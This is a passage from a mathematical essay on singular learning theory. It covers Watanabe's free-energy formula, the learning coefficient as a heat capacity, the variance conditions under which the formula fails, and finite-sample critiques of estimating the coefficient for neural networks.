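is the probability of the n observations, which statisticians call the evidence or the marginal likelihood. The informal derivation replaces the sample loss L_n with the expected loss L, so that the evidence depends only on the volume function V(ε). This gives the right coefficient of log n, but the replacement needs a justification that most introductions leave out, and there are models for which it fails.

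### The calculation with the expected loss

Let w₀ be an optimal parameter, so that L(w) = L(w₀) + K(w). The evidence is then exp(−nL(w₀)) times the integral of exp(−nK(w)) against the prior. Adding up this integral by loss value, as for the zeta function, gives

∫ exp(−nt) dV(t),

where V(t) is the prior-weighted volume. Mathematicians call this the Laplace transform of the volume. Parameters with an excess loss far below 1/n count almost fully and those far above 1/n hardly count, so the integral is roughly V(1/n), or cn^(−λ).

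The exact value for V(t) = ct^λ is

cλ ∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−nt) dt = cΓ(λ + 1) n^(−λ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Taking minus the logarithm gives

F_n ≈ nL(w₀) + λ log n − log(cΓ(λ + 1)).

The exponent of the volume has become the coefficient of log n. The power law only needs to hold for small t, because parameters with an excess loss above some fixed T contribute at most exp(−nT), which quickly becomes negligible as n grows.

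For K = w² with a uniform prior on [−1, 1], V(t) = √t, so c = 1 and λ = ½. The formula gives 0.886/√n, as does the Gaussian integral of ½exp(−nw²). Multiplying the number of observations by 100 divides this value by 10 and adds ½ log 100, or 2.3, to the free energy.

A logarithm in the volume leaves a smaller term. For K = x²y² on the square, where V(t) = √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)), the integral is very nearly

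(√π/4)(log n + 1.96)/√n.

The negative logarithm of the evidence is ½ log n − log log n plus a bounded amount. For multiplicity m, the log log n term becomes −(m − 1) log log n. This term is negative because the logarithmic factor in the volume increases the evidence.

### What tolerance n observations probe

By the same calculation, the excess loss t in the idealised posterior, which uses L instead of L_n, has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−nt). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/n and standard deviation √λ/n. With λ = 50 and n = 10,000, most of the posterior has an excess loss within about 0.0007 of 0.005. The posterior therefore depends mainly on the volume law at tolerances around λ/n, which shrink as n grows. If λ is less than 1, the standard deviation exceeds the mean and there is no well-defined typical value.

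The free energy is also a running total of prediction losses. By the rules of conditional probability, F_(n+1) − F_n is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to observation n + 1 after learning from the first n. The λ log n term grows by about λ/n at each step, so between 1,000 and 10,000 observations it adds λ log 10, or about 2.3λ. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) points out that the constant term of the free energy does not affect this prediction loss, because it cancels in the difference.

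### The learning coefficient as a heat capacity

In statistical physics, a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). The posterior has the same form, with loss as the energy and 1/n as the temperature. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) extends this comparison to the heat capacity, the rate at which a system's average energy rises with its temperature. In the idealised posterior, the average excess loss is λ/n, or λT, so the heat capacity is λ.

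LaMont and Wiggins define their version, the learning capacity, as

C = −n² dU/dn,

where U is the average loss in predicting one observation from the others. If U = L(w₀) + λ/n, then C = λ. They write this value as γ/2 and call γ the learning coefficient, so their coefficient is 2λ.

The comparison explains the value d/2 for regular models. By the equipartition theorem of classical physics, each coordinate that enters the energy as a square has an average energy of T/2. LaMont and Wiggins identify this with the 1/(2n) that each parameter of a regular model adds to the loss of its predictions. A coordinate that enters as w^(2k) has an average energy of T/(2k), since its learning coefficient is 1/(2k). A quartic coordinate contributes ¼ to the heat capacity, and a coordinate that does not affect the loss contributes nothing. For w₁² + w₂⁴, the heat capacity is ½ + ¼ = ¾.

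A product cannot be split up like this. The total heat capacity for x²y² slowly approaches ½, not ½ for each coordinate. The integral above gives 0.32 at n = 100 and 0.43 at n = 1,000,000. LaMont and Wiggins list an error of order 1/n for singular models, which is too small when m > 1, because the log log n term leaves an error of about (m − 1)/log n.

LaMont and Wiggins also compute cases in which equipartition fails. One is a model for the lifetimes of a mixture of two chemical species, with two decay rates and one mixing proportion as parameters. With 100 observations and both species equally common, the learning capacity is 1.5, the equipartition value of one half per parameter. When the second species is absent, its decay rate has no effect on the data, and the capacity drops to 0.61. They attribute the drop to the model effectively having a single parameter there, for which equipartition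 would give 0.5.

Another of their examples is a normal distribution whose mean must be a whole number in each of D dimensions. When there are too few data to tell neighbouring whole numbers apart, the capacity is D/2, as if the mean could vary continuously. Once there are enough data to identify the mean, the capacity falls to zero. Similarly, a degree of freedom in a quantum system "freezes out" when the temperature is too low to reach its first excited state. In terms of volume, V(ε) stops shrinking once only the correct whole number remains in each dimension, so its scaling exponent is zero.

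*Learning Capacity* (2023) uses the same definition, with the test loss as the average energy, and obtains a capacity of half the parameter count when the Hessian is positive definite. Lau and colleagues describe this capacity as a finite-n version of the learning coefficient.

There is a second way to vary the temperature, which keeps the data fixed and raises the likelihood to the power 1/T. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* gives the resulting expansion. In terms of loss, the posterior average of nL_n(w) at temperature T is

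nL_n(w₀) + λT + (a random term of order √T) + (a bounded random term).

Murfet and colleagues use this to interpret λ. If λ is small, samples from a warmer posterior fit the data only slightly worse. T = 1 is useless for measuring λ because all the terms after the first have similar sizes, but at higher temperatures λT becomes the largest of them. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) uses T = log n, at which the average has the same leading terms as the free energy. The estimator of Lau and colleagues samples near a trained network at this temperature, measures how far the total loss rises and divides by log n. The random term then shrinks relative to λ only like 1/√log n, a reduction by a factor of 3.7 at a million observations.

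### Adding the randomness of real data

A real posterior uses the sample loss L_n, which is random. Let f(x, w) be the increase in loss on an observation x when w replaces w₀:

f(x, w) = log p(x | w₀) − log p(x | w).

The average of f over the true distribution is K(w). Its sum over the sample, n(L_n(w) − L_n(w₀)), has mean nK(w) and a standard deviation √n times that of f. In the region that matters, nK(w) is around λ, so the fluctuations cannot vanish from the formula and have to stay comparable in size to nK(w) as n grows.

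In the running example they do. When the true slope is c = 0, y is pure noise. If the average square of the sampled inputs is exactly 1, the sum is

(n/2)(ab)² − √n · ab · ζ,

where ζ is the sum of all the products x_i y_i divided by √n, and is approximately standard normal. Completing the square shows that no choice of a and b can bring this below −ζ²/2. The best fit to the noise therefore lowers the total loss by ½ on average, whether there are a hundred observations or a million.

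Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, extends this argument to singular models. In resolved coordinates, after absorbing the non-vanishing factor, K = u^(2k), where u^k is short for the product u₁^(k₁) ⋯ u_d^(k_d). Suppose that f is divisible by u^k, so that f = u^k A(x, u) for some analytic function A. The sum over the sample then becomes

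n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u),

where ξ_n(u) is the sum of u^k − A(X_i, u) over the observations, divided by √n. Each term of that sum has mean zero. By a version of the central limit theorem for functions, ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

Writing s = √n u^k turns the exponent into

s² − sξ_n = (s − ξ_n/2)² − ξ_n²/4,

which is never below −ξ_n²/4. However many parameters there are to choose from, the gain from fitting noise stays bounded as long as ξ_n does.

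To turn this into a statement about the free energy, one also needs an upper bound on the exponent. Since |sξ_n| is at most ½(s² + ξ_n²), the exponent lies between

½nK − ½ξ_n² and (3/2)nK + ½ξ_n².

Let M be the largest value of |ξ_n| over the resolved space. The evidence from real data lies between exp(−M²/2) times the idealised evidence for 3n/2 observations and exp(M²/2) times the idealised evidence for n/2 observations. Halving n lowers λ log n by λ log 2, and multiplying n by 3/2 raises it by λ log 1.5. The fluctuations therefore change the free energy by a bounded amount and do not change the coefficients of log n and log log n.

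The argument depends on being able to divide f by u^k, and Watanabe stresses that this takes both resolution of singularities and a condition on the variance. Resolution is necessary because the ratio of f to √K usually has no single limit at an optimal parameter. For a two-dimensional normal distribution with mean (w₁, w₂) and true mean zero,

K = ½(w₁² + w₂²) and f = K − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂.

Near the origin, f/√K approaches a different value along each direction, so it is not a continuous function there. After the blow-up w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂,

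f = u₁(½u₁(1 + u₂²) − x₁ − u₂x₂),

and the second factor is smooth even at u₁ = 0, because the slope u₂ now records the direction.

The other requirement is relatively finite variance. It demands a positive constant c₀ such that, for every parameter w,

K(w) ≥ c₀ · (average of f(x, w)²).

If K vanishes like u^(2k), the average of f² must vanish at least as fast, so f must contain the factor u^k. Without the condition, f could vanish more slowly than √K, and ξ_n would diverge near the optimal parameters.

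Relatively finite variance holds automatically when the model can represent the truth. In that case exp(−f) averages to 1, so K is also the average of f + exp(−f) − 1, which is close to f²/2 for small f. The condition also holds when a unique optimal parameter has a positive definite Hessian, even if the model cannot represent the truth. The condition is in doubt when the model is singular and cannot represent the truth. The excess loss K(w) measures how much worse w predicts than w₀, while the average of f² measures how different their predictions are. Relatively finite variance rules out parameters whose predictions differ noticeably from the best ones but are almost equally good.

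Randomness changes one of the informal results. For a normal distribution with unknown mean a, variance 1, true mean zero and a flat prior, K = a²/2 and λ = ½. The idealised posterior has a mean excess loss of 1/(2n). The real posterior centres on the sample mean, which is typically about 1/√n from the true mean, so its mean excess loss, averaged over datasets, is 1/n, twice as large. In general, Watanabe finds (λ + ν)/n, where the constant ν, called the singular fluctuation, equals d/2 in a regular model that contains the truth. The value λ/n is correct for the excess loss of the Bayes predictive distribution, which is the average of the model's predictions over the posterior.

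### The free-energy theorem

With these conditions in place, Watanabe's theorem states that

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

The first term is the total loss of an optimal parameter on the observed data. It contains L_n rather than L because the difference between nL_n(w₀) and nL(w₀) would be much larger than the other terms. In the running example with c = 0 and a million observations, nL(w₀) is about 1,419,000, and nL_n(w₀) varies around it with a standard deviation of about 700. The second term is only 6.9. It can still be isolated because F_n contains the same random fluctuation as nL_n(w₀), so subtracting nL_n(w₀) from F_n removes the fluctuation. Averaged over data sets, the first term becomes nL(w₀).

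The coefficient λ and the multiplicity m are the same as in the volume law. For a regular model, the formula becomes the one behind the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the standard large-sample approximation to the free energy. At a million observations, log log n is only 2.6, so the third term is small unless m is large.

The O_p(1) term is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) writes it as a function of ξ_n plus a part that vanishes. The remainder also contains the prefactor of the volume, which may well be large at practical sample sizes.

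The theorem is about the exact Bayesian posterior. Variational Bayes replaces this posterior with a simpler distribution in which groups of parameters are independent. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* notes that the variational free energy has a different coefficient of log n in singular cases.

Lau and colleagues state a local version, in which the integral runs over a small ball around a local minimum w*. In the main text they write it as nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n with a remainder smaller than log log n, which is correct only for m = 1. In the appendix they give the full formula, and they assume relatively finite variance within the ball and require that no equally good parameter in the ball has a smaller local coefficient.

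Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the formula to agents that learn from rewards. They replace loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The data are recorded episodes, which may come from different versions of the agent, so the observations are independent but not identically distributed. Their proof therefore needs a more general central limit theorem and a new condition. They measure each episode's reward against the best achievable from its own starting point so that the condition can hold when episodes start at random.

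### Two equally good distributions

Relatively finite variance fails whenever two different distributions both minimize the expected loss. K is then zero at both, but the average of f² is positive at the second because its predictions differ from those of the first.

Suppose the data are standard normal with mean 0, and the model can produce a mean of ½ or −½ but nothing in between. The two best distributions have the same expected loss. On an observation x, their losses differ by x, so their total losses on n observations differ by the sum of the data, which has standard deviation √n. At n = 1,000,000, the standard deviation is 1,000, while log n is 13.8. The posterior almost always puts nearly all its weight on whichever mean fits the sample better.

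Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, work out what happens to the free energy. They allow any finite number of equally good distributions, each of which satisfies the variance condition within its own region of parameter space. Averaged over data sets, the free energy is

nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1).

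The new term arises because F_n follows the smallest of several random losses, and the average of a minimum is lower than the minimum of the averages. For two distributions, μ = √(v/2π), where v is the variance of the difference between their losses on one observation. In the example, v = 1, so μ = 0.40 and the new term is about −400 at a million observations.

The coefficient of log n changes too. Nagayasu and Watanabe obtain λ̂ by averaging the coefficients of the regions, weighted by the probability that each has the lowest sample loss. If two regions have coefficients 1 and 2, and each has the lowest sample loss with probability 1/2, then λ̂ is 1.5. The volume law for the same model has exponent 1, because the region with coefficient 1 contains nearly all the near-optimal volume as ε goes to zero. So the volume and free-energy readings give different numbers here, although the informal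 derivation treats them as equivalent.

Their worked example fits a very small neural network to a true curve that rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0, symmetrically about x = 0. The network is a single sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a slope and an offset, so it can follow the rise or the fall but not both. The best-fitting rising and falling sigmoids are mirror images, with slopes of 5.13 and −5.13. Nagayasu and Watanabe computed the average free energy for samples of n = 100 to 600 observations, from at least 10,000 simulated data sets per sample size. The gap between these averages and their formula stayed roughly constant as n grew, as it should if only the bounded term is missing. The example checks only the mean, in one two-parameter model at small n.

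The rising and falling sigmoids are different functions whose losses are equal only on average, whereas two copies of a network with swapped hidden neurons have equal losses on every sample.

Exact ties of this kind usually require a symmetry, but a near tie has the same effect until n is large enough. If the expected losses of two distributions differ by δ, their expected totals over n observations differ by nδ. When v is about 1, random variation of order √n is larger than that difference until n reaches about 1/δ², which is a million observations for δ = 0.001.

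Nagayasu and Watanabe also conclude that the average prediction loss is lower than L(w₀) by μ/(2√n), provided it has a regular expansion in n. They attribute this to the posterior concentrating on whichever distribution is closer to the data. But that doesn't improve predictions of new observations, which both distributions predict equally well on average. In the example with means ½ and −½, the gain comes from the rare samples that both distributions fit almost equally well. The predictive distribution is then a mixture of the two, which is closer to the true distribution than either alone.

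### A single best distribution can also fail

Relatively finite variance can fail even with a unique best distribution, as an example in Watanabe's 2010 paper shows. The data are two-dimensional, normal and centred at the origin. The model's mean must lie on the curve

(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)),

whose squared distance from the origin is a⁴ + 1. The best parameter is a = 0, with excess loss a⁴/2, so the volume law has exponent ¼. Near that point the curve almost follows the unit circle, all of whose points would be equally good. Changing a moves the mean sideways by about a, which changes the loss on single observations by an amount of order a, but the expected loss rises only with a⁴. The average of f² is therefore about a², far larger than K.

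The total excess loss on a sample is approximately

na⁴/2 − √n · a · ζ,

with ζ standard normal. The minimum is not near n^(−1/4), where the volume law would put it, but at a distance of order n^(−1/6), and its depth grows like n^(1/3). At a million observations it averages about −50, compared with 3.5 for ¼ log n. Even the coefficient of log n is different: the curvature at the shifted minimum grows like n^(2/3), so the integral around it contributes ⅓ log n instead of ¼ log n. Watanabe shows that the average excess loss of the posterior falls only like n^(−2/3), much more slowly than 1/n.

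Both failures come from replacing the sample loss with the expected loss. The geometry is sound, since K is analytic and its volume follows Watanabe's volume theorem with exponent λ. Nagayasu and Watanabe predict that the resulting correction is at most of order √n, but their paper leaves open the general case without the variance condition.

### Whether the condition holds in practice

Lau and colleagues note that the condition holds automatically in some of their experiments, where a network of the same architecture generated the labels. They say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for their experiments with real data. Real images and text do not come from a neural network of the architecture under study, so the guarantee for models that contain the truth does not apply. The alternative condition, a unique minimum with a positive definite Hessian, rarely holds for neural networks.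 The free-energy formula is therefore a working assumption for networks trained on real data.

Working locally helps with one of the two failures. A small ball around w* excludes equally good distributions elsewhere in parameter space, so they cannot affect the local free energy. But the ball does not exclude Watanabe's curve, where the failure occurs arbitrarily close to the optimal parameter.

The local version can also lose the automatic guarantee even when the model can represent the true distribution exactly. At a local minimum whose loss is above the global minimum, the best distribution within a small enough ball is not the true one. Synthetic labels therefore do not ensure that the guarantee holds for a network that ends training at such a minimum.

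## What the exponent says at finite tolerance and finite data

Even when a loss meets every condition of the volume and free-energy theorems, λ describes only the limit as the tolerance goes to zero or the number of observations n goes to infinity. Real datasets are finite, so a trained network's posterior depends mainly on the volume at nonzero excess losses, around λ/n. At these tolerances, the prefactor, the shape of the loss farther from its minimum and the number of parameters can all matter more than the exponent.

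### Small exponents and large volumes

The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases, which does not determine how large the volume is. Popular accounts nevertheless often equate a small coefficient with a large volume. According to *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), a blog post, regions of the optimal set with more volume have lower free energy, and the local learning coefficient is another way to measure this. Lau and colleagues caption their pictures of w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴ with the rule "Lower λ(w*) means more volume", which holds for that pair at every tolerance but not in general.

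On the interval from −1 to 1, the functions 10⁻⁴w² and w⁴ have learning coefficients ½ and ¼. By the rule that a smaller coefficient means more near-optimal volume, the quartic should have more. The intervals where each function is at most ε have lengths 200√ε (up to the maximum of 2) and 2ε^(1/4), respectively.

| Tolerance ε | Length for 10⁻⁴w² | Length for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 0.2 |
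| 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 0.063 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.002 | 0.0063 |

The quartic has more volume than the quadratic only below ε = 10⁻⁸. Carroll's forum remark that the higher power has more volume close to the minimum is correct, but how close depends on the coefficient. For δw² and w⁴, the threshold is ε = δ², which is 0.01 in Carroll's example of w²/10 and 10⁻⁸ here.

With a uniform prior, the idealised evidence at large n is 88.6/√n for the shallow bowl and 0.906/n^(1/4) for the quartic. The two are equal at about 91 million observations. With less data, the evidence is higher for the shallow bowl, even though it has the larger learning coefficient.

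The slope of log V against log ε explains the crossing point. λ is the limit of this slope as ε goes to zero, whereas the volume at a given tolerance depends on the slopes at all larger ones:

log V(1) − log V(ε) = ∫ (slope at t) dt/t,

with the integral running from ε to 1. The shallow bowl fills the whole interval down to ε = 10⁻⁴, so its slope is 0 until then and ½ afterwards. The quartic has slope ¼ throughout. By ε = 10⁻⁸, the bowl has gone through four powers of ten at slope ½ and the quartic through eight at slope ¼, so both have shrunk by a factor of 100.

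### Estimating the volume itself

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI estimate V(ε) directly, as the probability that a network with randomly initialised weights behaves like a given trained network. They measure the difference in behaviour by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two networks' outputs, averaged over a set of inputs, and usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). They weight parameters by the Gaussian distribution used for initialisation because the ordinary volume can be infinite. In one of their data sets of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are blank in every test image, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value.

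Their method picks a random direction from the trained network, finds the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff, and repeats this for a hundred or more directions. With N parameters, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. The sample average is correct in expectation, but rare directions with large r contribute nearly all of that expectation. If the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with half its semi-axes of length 1 and half of length 10, nearly every random direction gives r ≈ 1.41. A ball of the same volume has radius 3.16, so a typical sample underestimates the volume by about 352 orders of magnitude. For neural networks, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the typical shortfall is millions of orders of magnitude.

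Sampling flat directions more often reduces the underestimate of the volume. The method identifies these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps for each parameter. Large overestimates are very unlikely, because the chance that an estimate is at least k times the true volume is at most 1/k. So when two versions of the method disagree widely, the larger estimate is almost certainly closer to the truth.

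For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. The volume fell as training progressed, which they interpret as the network containing more information. They also trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, one with an extra loss term that encouraged bad performance on a separate "poison" set. The poisoned classifier still fitted its training data but generalised worse. It ended training with the smaller volume, although it had the larger volume for much of the first 30,000 or so steps.

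This compares V(ε) between unrelated networks at the same cutoff, which is not possible from λ alone. Both volume estimates are too low by an unknown amount, so the comparison assumes that this amount does not differ too much between the two networks. It helps that the final order was the same with and without the adjustment for flat directions.

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff, log V changed with a slope of about N/2, as it would for a quadratic bowl with no flat directions. In practice, estimates of the local learning coefficient are lower. They suspect that the difference comes from using divergence in place of the training loss, or from the Gaussian weighting. But their method could produce this slope by itself. Consider a loss that is the sum of the squares of 500 out of 1,000 parameters, so that λ = 250. Along nearly every random direction, the loss reaches the tolerance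 ε at r ≈ √(2ε), so r^1000 scales as ε^500 and the measured slope is 500. A method would measure 250 only if it sampled the flat directions heavily enough for the Gaussian weighting to cut them off.

Their definition of the region also raises the slope, because it includes a parameter only if the straight line to it from the trained network stays below the cutoff. In the running example with c = 2, the near-optimal strip follows the hyperbola ab = 2, and a tangent line leaves the strip after a distance proportional to ε^(1/4). The part of the strip that straight lines can reach therefore has area proportional to ε^(3/4), while the whole strip has area proportional to √ε. So the slope of N/2 is weak evidence that the trained networks have no degenerate directions.

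A sampler that estimates λ could provide a check. It measures slopes, but running it at a series of temperatures and adding up the results, much as in the integral above, gives a volume. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this technique, thermodynamic integration, as a much slower and potentially more accurate benchmark for their method.

### Slopes that have not reached their limit

For the cross-shaped loss x²y², the logarithm in the volume formula lowers the slope to

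½ − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)).

The slope is 0.437 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 0.466 at ε = 10⁻¹², and it comes within 0.01 of its limit only at about ε = 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Fitting a straight line to log V over a practical range of tolerances would give a good fit but too small an exponent.

The error can be much larger for a loss such as w⁴ + 0.001w². The quadratic term dominates near zero, so λ = ½. But the quartic term is larger wherever |w| exceeds 0.032, so at tolerances well above 10⁻⁶ the volume shrinks almost as it does for w⁴ alone.

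| Tolerance ε | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for x²y² | 0.349 | 0.411 | 0.437 | 0.451 | 0.466 |
| Slope for w⁴ + 0.001w² | 0.251 | 0.262 | 0.362 | 0.495 | 0.500 |

An experimenter who stopped at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would see that the slope had barely changed over two powers of ten, conclude that it had converged, and report about ¼, roughly half the true λ. That value is wrong as an estimate of λ, but it describes the posterior for 10,000 observations much better than λ does, because that posterior is concentrated at tolerances around 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, where the slope is 0.27.

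### Constants that grow with the number of parameters

The prefactor adds a term to the free energy that does not depend on n. In a model with a few parameters, λ log n soon exceeds this term. In a regular model with a million parameters, doubling every curvature multiplies the volume by 2^(−500,000) and adds ½ · 1,000,000 · log 2, or about 347,000, to the free energy. A difference of 40 between two learning coefficients changes the free energy by 40 log n, or about 550 at a million observations. n would have to be about 10^3763 for 40 log n to reach 347,000.

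Lau and colleagues describe the curvature constant as less significant than the exponent, though they note that it can distinguish minima. This is right as the tolerance goes to zero with the number of parameters fixed. But at a million parameters and a million observations, an increase of 0.11% in every curvature cancels a difference of 40 in λ. The curvatures of two minima of the same network may differ by much less than a factor of two, but they would have to agree, in geometric mean, to about one part in a thousand before a difference of 40 in λ could determine which minimum is favored.

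The relevant tolerance, λ/n, is not small. For a regular model with a million parameters and a million observations, it is 0.5 nats per observation. *Learning Capacity* reports a total test loss of 0.43 for one of its image classifiers, so an excess of 0.5 would more than double it. A theory of vanishingly small excess loss is of little use for describing such a posterior unless the volume law also holds far from the minimum.

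### Exact singularities are fragile

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), Dmitry Vaintrob turns difficulties of this kind into a general objection to singular learning theory (SLT). Vaintrob accepts that the theory's predictions become exact as n goes to infinity for any fixed network and data distribution, but objects that real networks may be far from this limit, partly because the errors at finite n can grow with the number of parameters. In the worst case they grow exponentially, as in the calculation that led to 10^3763 observations.

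The limit also depends on fine details of the loss. Anyone who applies the theory to a complicated network has to argue that its loss resembles an idealised loss with a known singularity, but even a tiny discrepancy between the two can change the limit. For example, adding 0.001w² to w⁴ raises λ from ¼ to ½. Vaintrob mentions several sources of discrepancy, such as limited numerical precision and the error a network makes when its sigmoids approximate a polynomial. Losses with a degenerate minimum have measure zero among all possible losses, so a randomly chosen loss would almost certainly not be one of them. Vaintrob therefore expects the true limit for a realistic network to be that of a regular model, apart from small corrections due to the architecture's symmetries.

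Unlike random functions, neural network losses have symmetries that remain however the data change. In the running example, moving the true slope c away from zero removes the crossing of the two axes but leaves a valley, so λ stays at ½ instead of rising to d/2 = 1.

For larger networks, though, the numbers support Vaintrob's view that the corrections are small. Each hidden neuron of a ReLU network has one rescaling symmetry, which lowers λ by ½ if nothing else is degenerate. *Learning Capacity* includes a network with 100 hidden neurons and 78,902 weights. These symmetries lower its λ from 39,451 to 39,401, while the paper's estimate of its capacity, a finite-n counterpart of λ, is about 600. Weights attached to permanently blank pixels would lower λ further. But if most of the gap comes from directions that are nearly but not exactly flat, the gap will close as n grows.

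Vaintrob concedes that worst-case arguments are often too pessimistic, since approximations in physics regularly work long before theory guarantees it. It is therefore more useful to ask which learning problems, and at which scales, behave as some idealised singular loss predicts. Vaintrob gives two examples where he thinks no such loss predicts the behaviour.

The first is modular addition, in which a network learns to add numbers that wrap around at a fixed value, like hours on a clock. Networks often memorise the training examples of this task long before they generalise, which is called grokking. Vaintrob relies on a mean-field analysis, which describes a wide network by the statistical distribution of its neurons. In this description, Bayesian learning amounts to drawing each hidden neuron's input weights independently from one fixed distribution, and the output is approximately right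 because the errors of many neurons average out.

To leading order, every neuron then contributes the same amount to the free energy, given by an integral over the distribution of weights. The resulting coefficient is generally irrational, whereas λ must be rational. Vaintrob reports that experiments confirm the predictions and that, in an idealised setting, they hold for any n below a bound that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. This is compatible with Watanabe's theorem, which concerns the limit as n goes to infinity. But if the analysis is right, no singularity at a single parameter explains the free energy at realistic sample sizes. Mean-field theory is an approximation too, as Vaintrob acknowledges, and the example covers only one task with a squared-error loss.

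Vaintrob's other case is matrix factorisation, where a model learns two matrices whose product should equal a target matrix M. This is the running example with matrices in place of a, b and c. It resembles LoRA, a common technique that represents a large weight matrix, or a change to one, as the product of two thin matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and the degeneracy depends on how many of M's singular values are exactly zero. For two k × k matrices with k even, λ is k²/2 if none are zero and 3k²/8 if all are.

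The weight matrices of trained networks have many small singular values but no clear group of zeros. Vaintrob cites evidence that the bulk of them roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. To apply the theory, one would have to treat all values after some cutoff as zero and all earlier ones as clearly nonzero. Up to constant factors, a singular value s is negligible while n is far below 1/s² and clearly nonzero once n is far above it. With α = 0.4 and a cutoff after the 500th value, no n works, because it would have to be both far above 144.3 and far below 144.5.

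Vaintrob reports that the theory's formula, applied with such a cutoff, does not reproduce even the power law of the exact free energy, but does not show the calculation. The argument about the missing gap is convincing without it. Extending that argument from one factorised matrix to a whole network is less convincing, and Vaintrob lists this among the possible objections, along with the concern that the part of the spectrum outside the power law may matter most.

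A defender of the theory can answer that scientists routinely apply asymptotic formulas at finite sizes, and that only tests and calculations can show where they work. Lau and colleagues ran such a test on very large deep linear networks and found that the estimated values agreed with the theoretical ones, so a large number of parameters need not make the estimates inaccurate. But a deep linear network can represent the linear target in those experiments exactly, so the singularity is exact too, and Vaintrob doubts that this is true for real data. A more decisive test would compare the log n term with the supposedly smaller terms at the sample size where a network begins to generalise.

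### Capacity at a finite scale

Practitioners can also stop claiming to measure the limit. An estimate at finite n then describes the loss at one scale, and it can be informative whether or not it is close to λ. Vaintrob endorses such measurements, would call the estimate a heat capacity, and cites a paper written with Nina Panickssery as evidence of their value. In that paper, the estimates track the difference between networks that memorise modular addition and networks that generalise.

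The learning capacity C(n) of LaMont and Wiggins makes the dependence on scale explicit. Even a regular model can have a C(n) far below λ. Let the loss be ½(h₁w₁² + ⋯ + h_d w_d²) with curvatures h_i = 1/i², a million parameters and a standard normal prior on each. Every curvature is positive, so λ is exactly 500,000. Using the expected loss, the capacity is

C(n) = ½ Σ (nh_i/(1 + nh_i))²,

so a direction counts fully only once nh_i is well above 1. C(n) is 39 at 10,000 observations and 392 at a million, and it reaches 496,700 at 10¹⁴. This model has no singularity anywhere, so a measured capacity far below d/2 is not evidence of one.

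In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari estimated C(n) for neural networks at sample sizes of up to 50,000 for images and two million for text. At each of roughly 15 sample sizes, they trained 100 networks on resampled data and measured the loss on examples left out of training. They fitted a smooth curve to this loss as a function of n and calculated C(n) from the curve's derivative. At the largest sample sizes, they found the following values.

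| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 neurons | Handwritten digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet (convolutional) | Handwritten digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | Small photographs | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide-ResNet (convolutional) | Small photographs | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | Text | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

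All of these are below 2% of the number of weights, though for the handwritten digits the uncertainty is almost as large as the estimate. The capacity also depended on the data. For one network on synthetic data, it fell from 1,117 to 70 as the inputs became closer to low-dimensional.

For most networks the capacity rose with n and then levelled off. The levelling off is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen, Chang and Chaudhari fitted a sigmoid in log n to the capacity, and a sigmoid always levels off. However, they report similar results with a polynomial. Their alternative method, based on sampling, gave much higher values, which for the photographs did not level off at large n.

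An appendix to *Learning Capacity* equates the capacity with λ as n goes to infinity and presents the procedure as an effective way to calculate λ. The limit is correct under the conditions of the free-energy theorem, but a plateau at 50,000 observations may not be the limit. For w⁴ + 0.001w², where λ is 0.5, the capacity is 0.25 at 1,000 observations and reaches 0.49 only at about 100 million.

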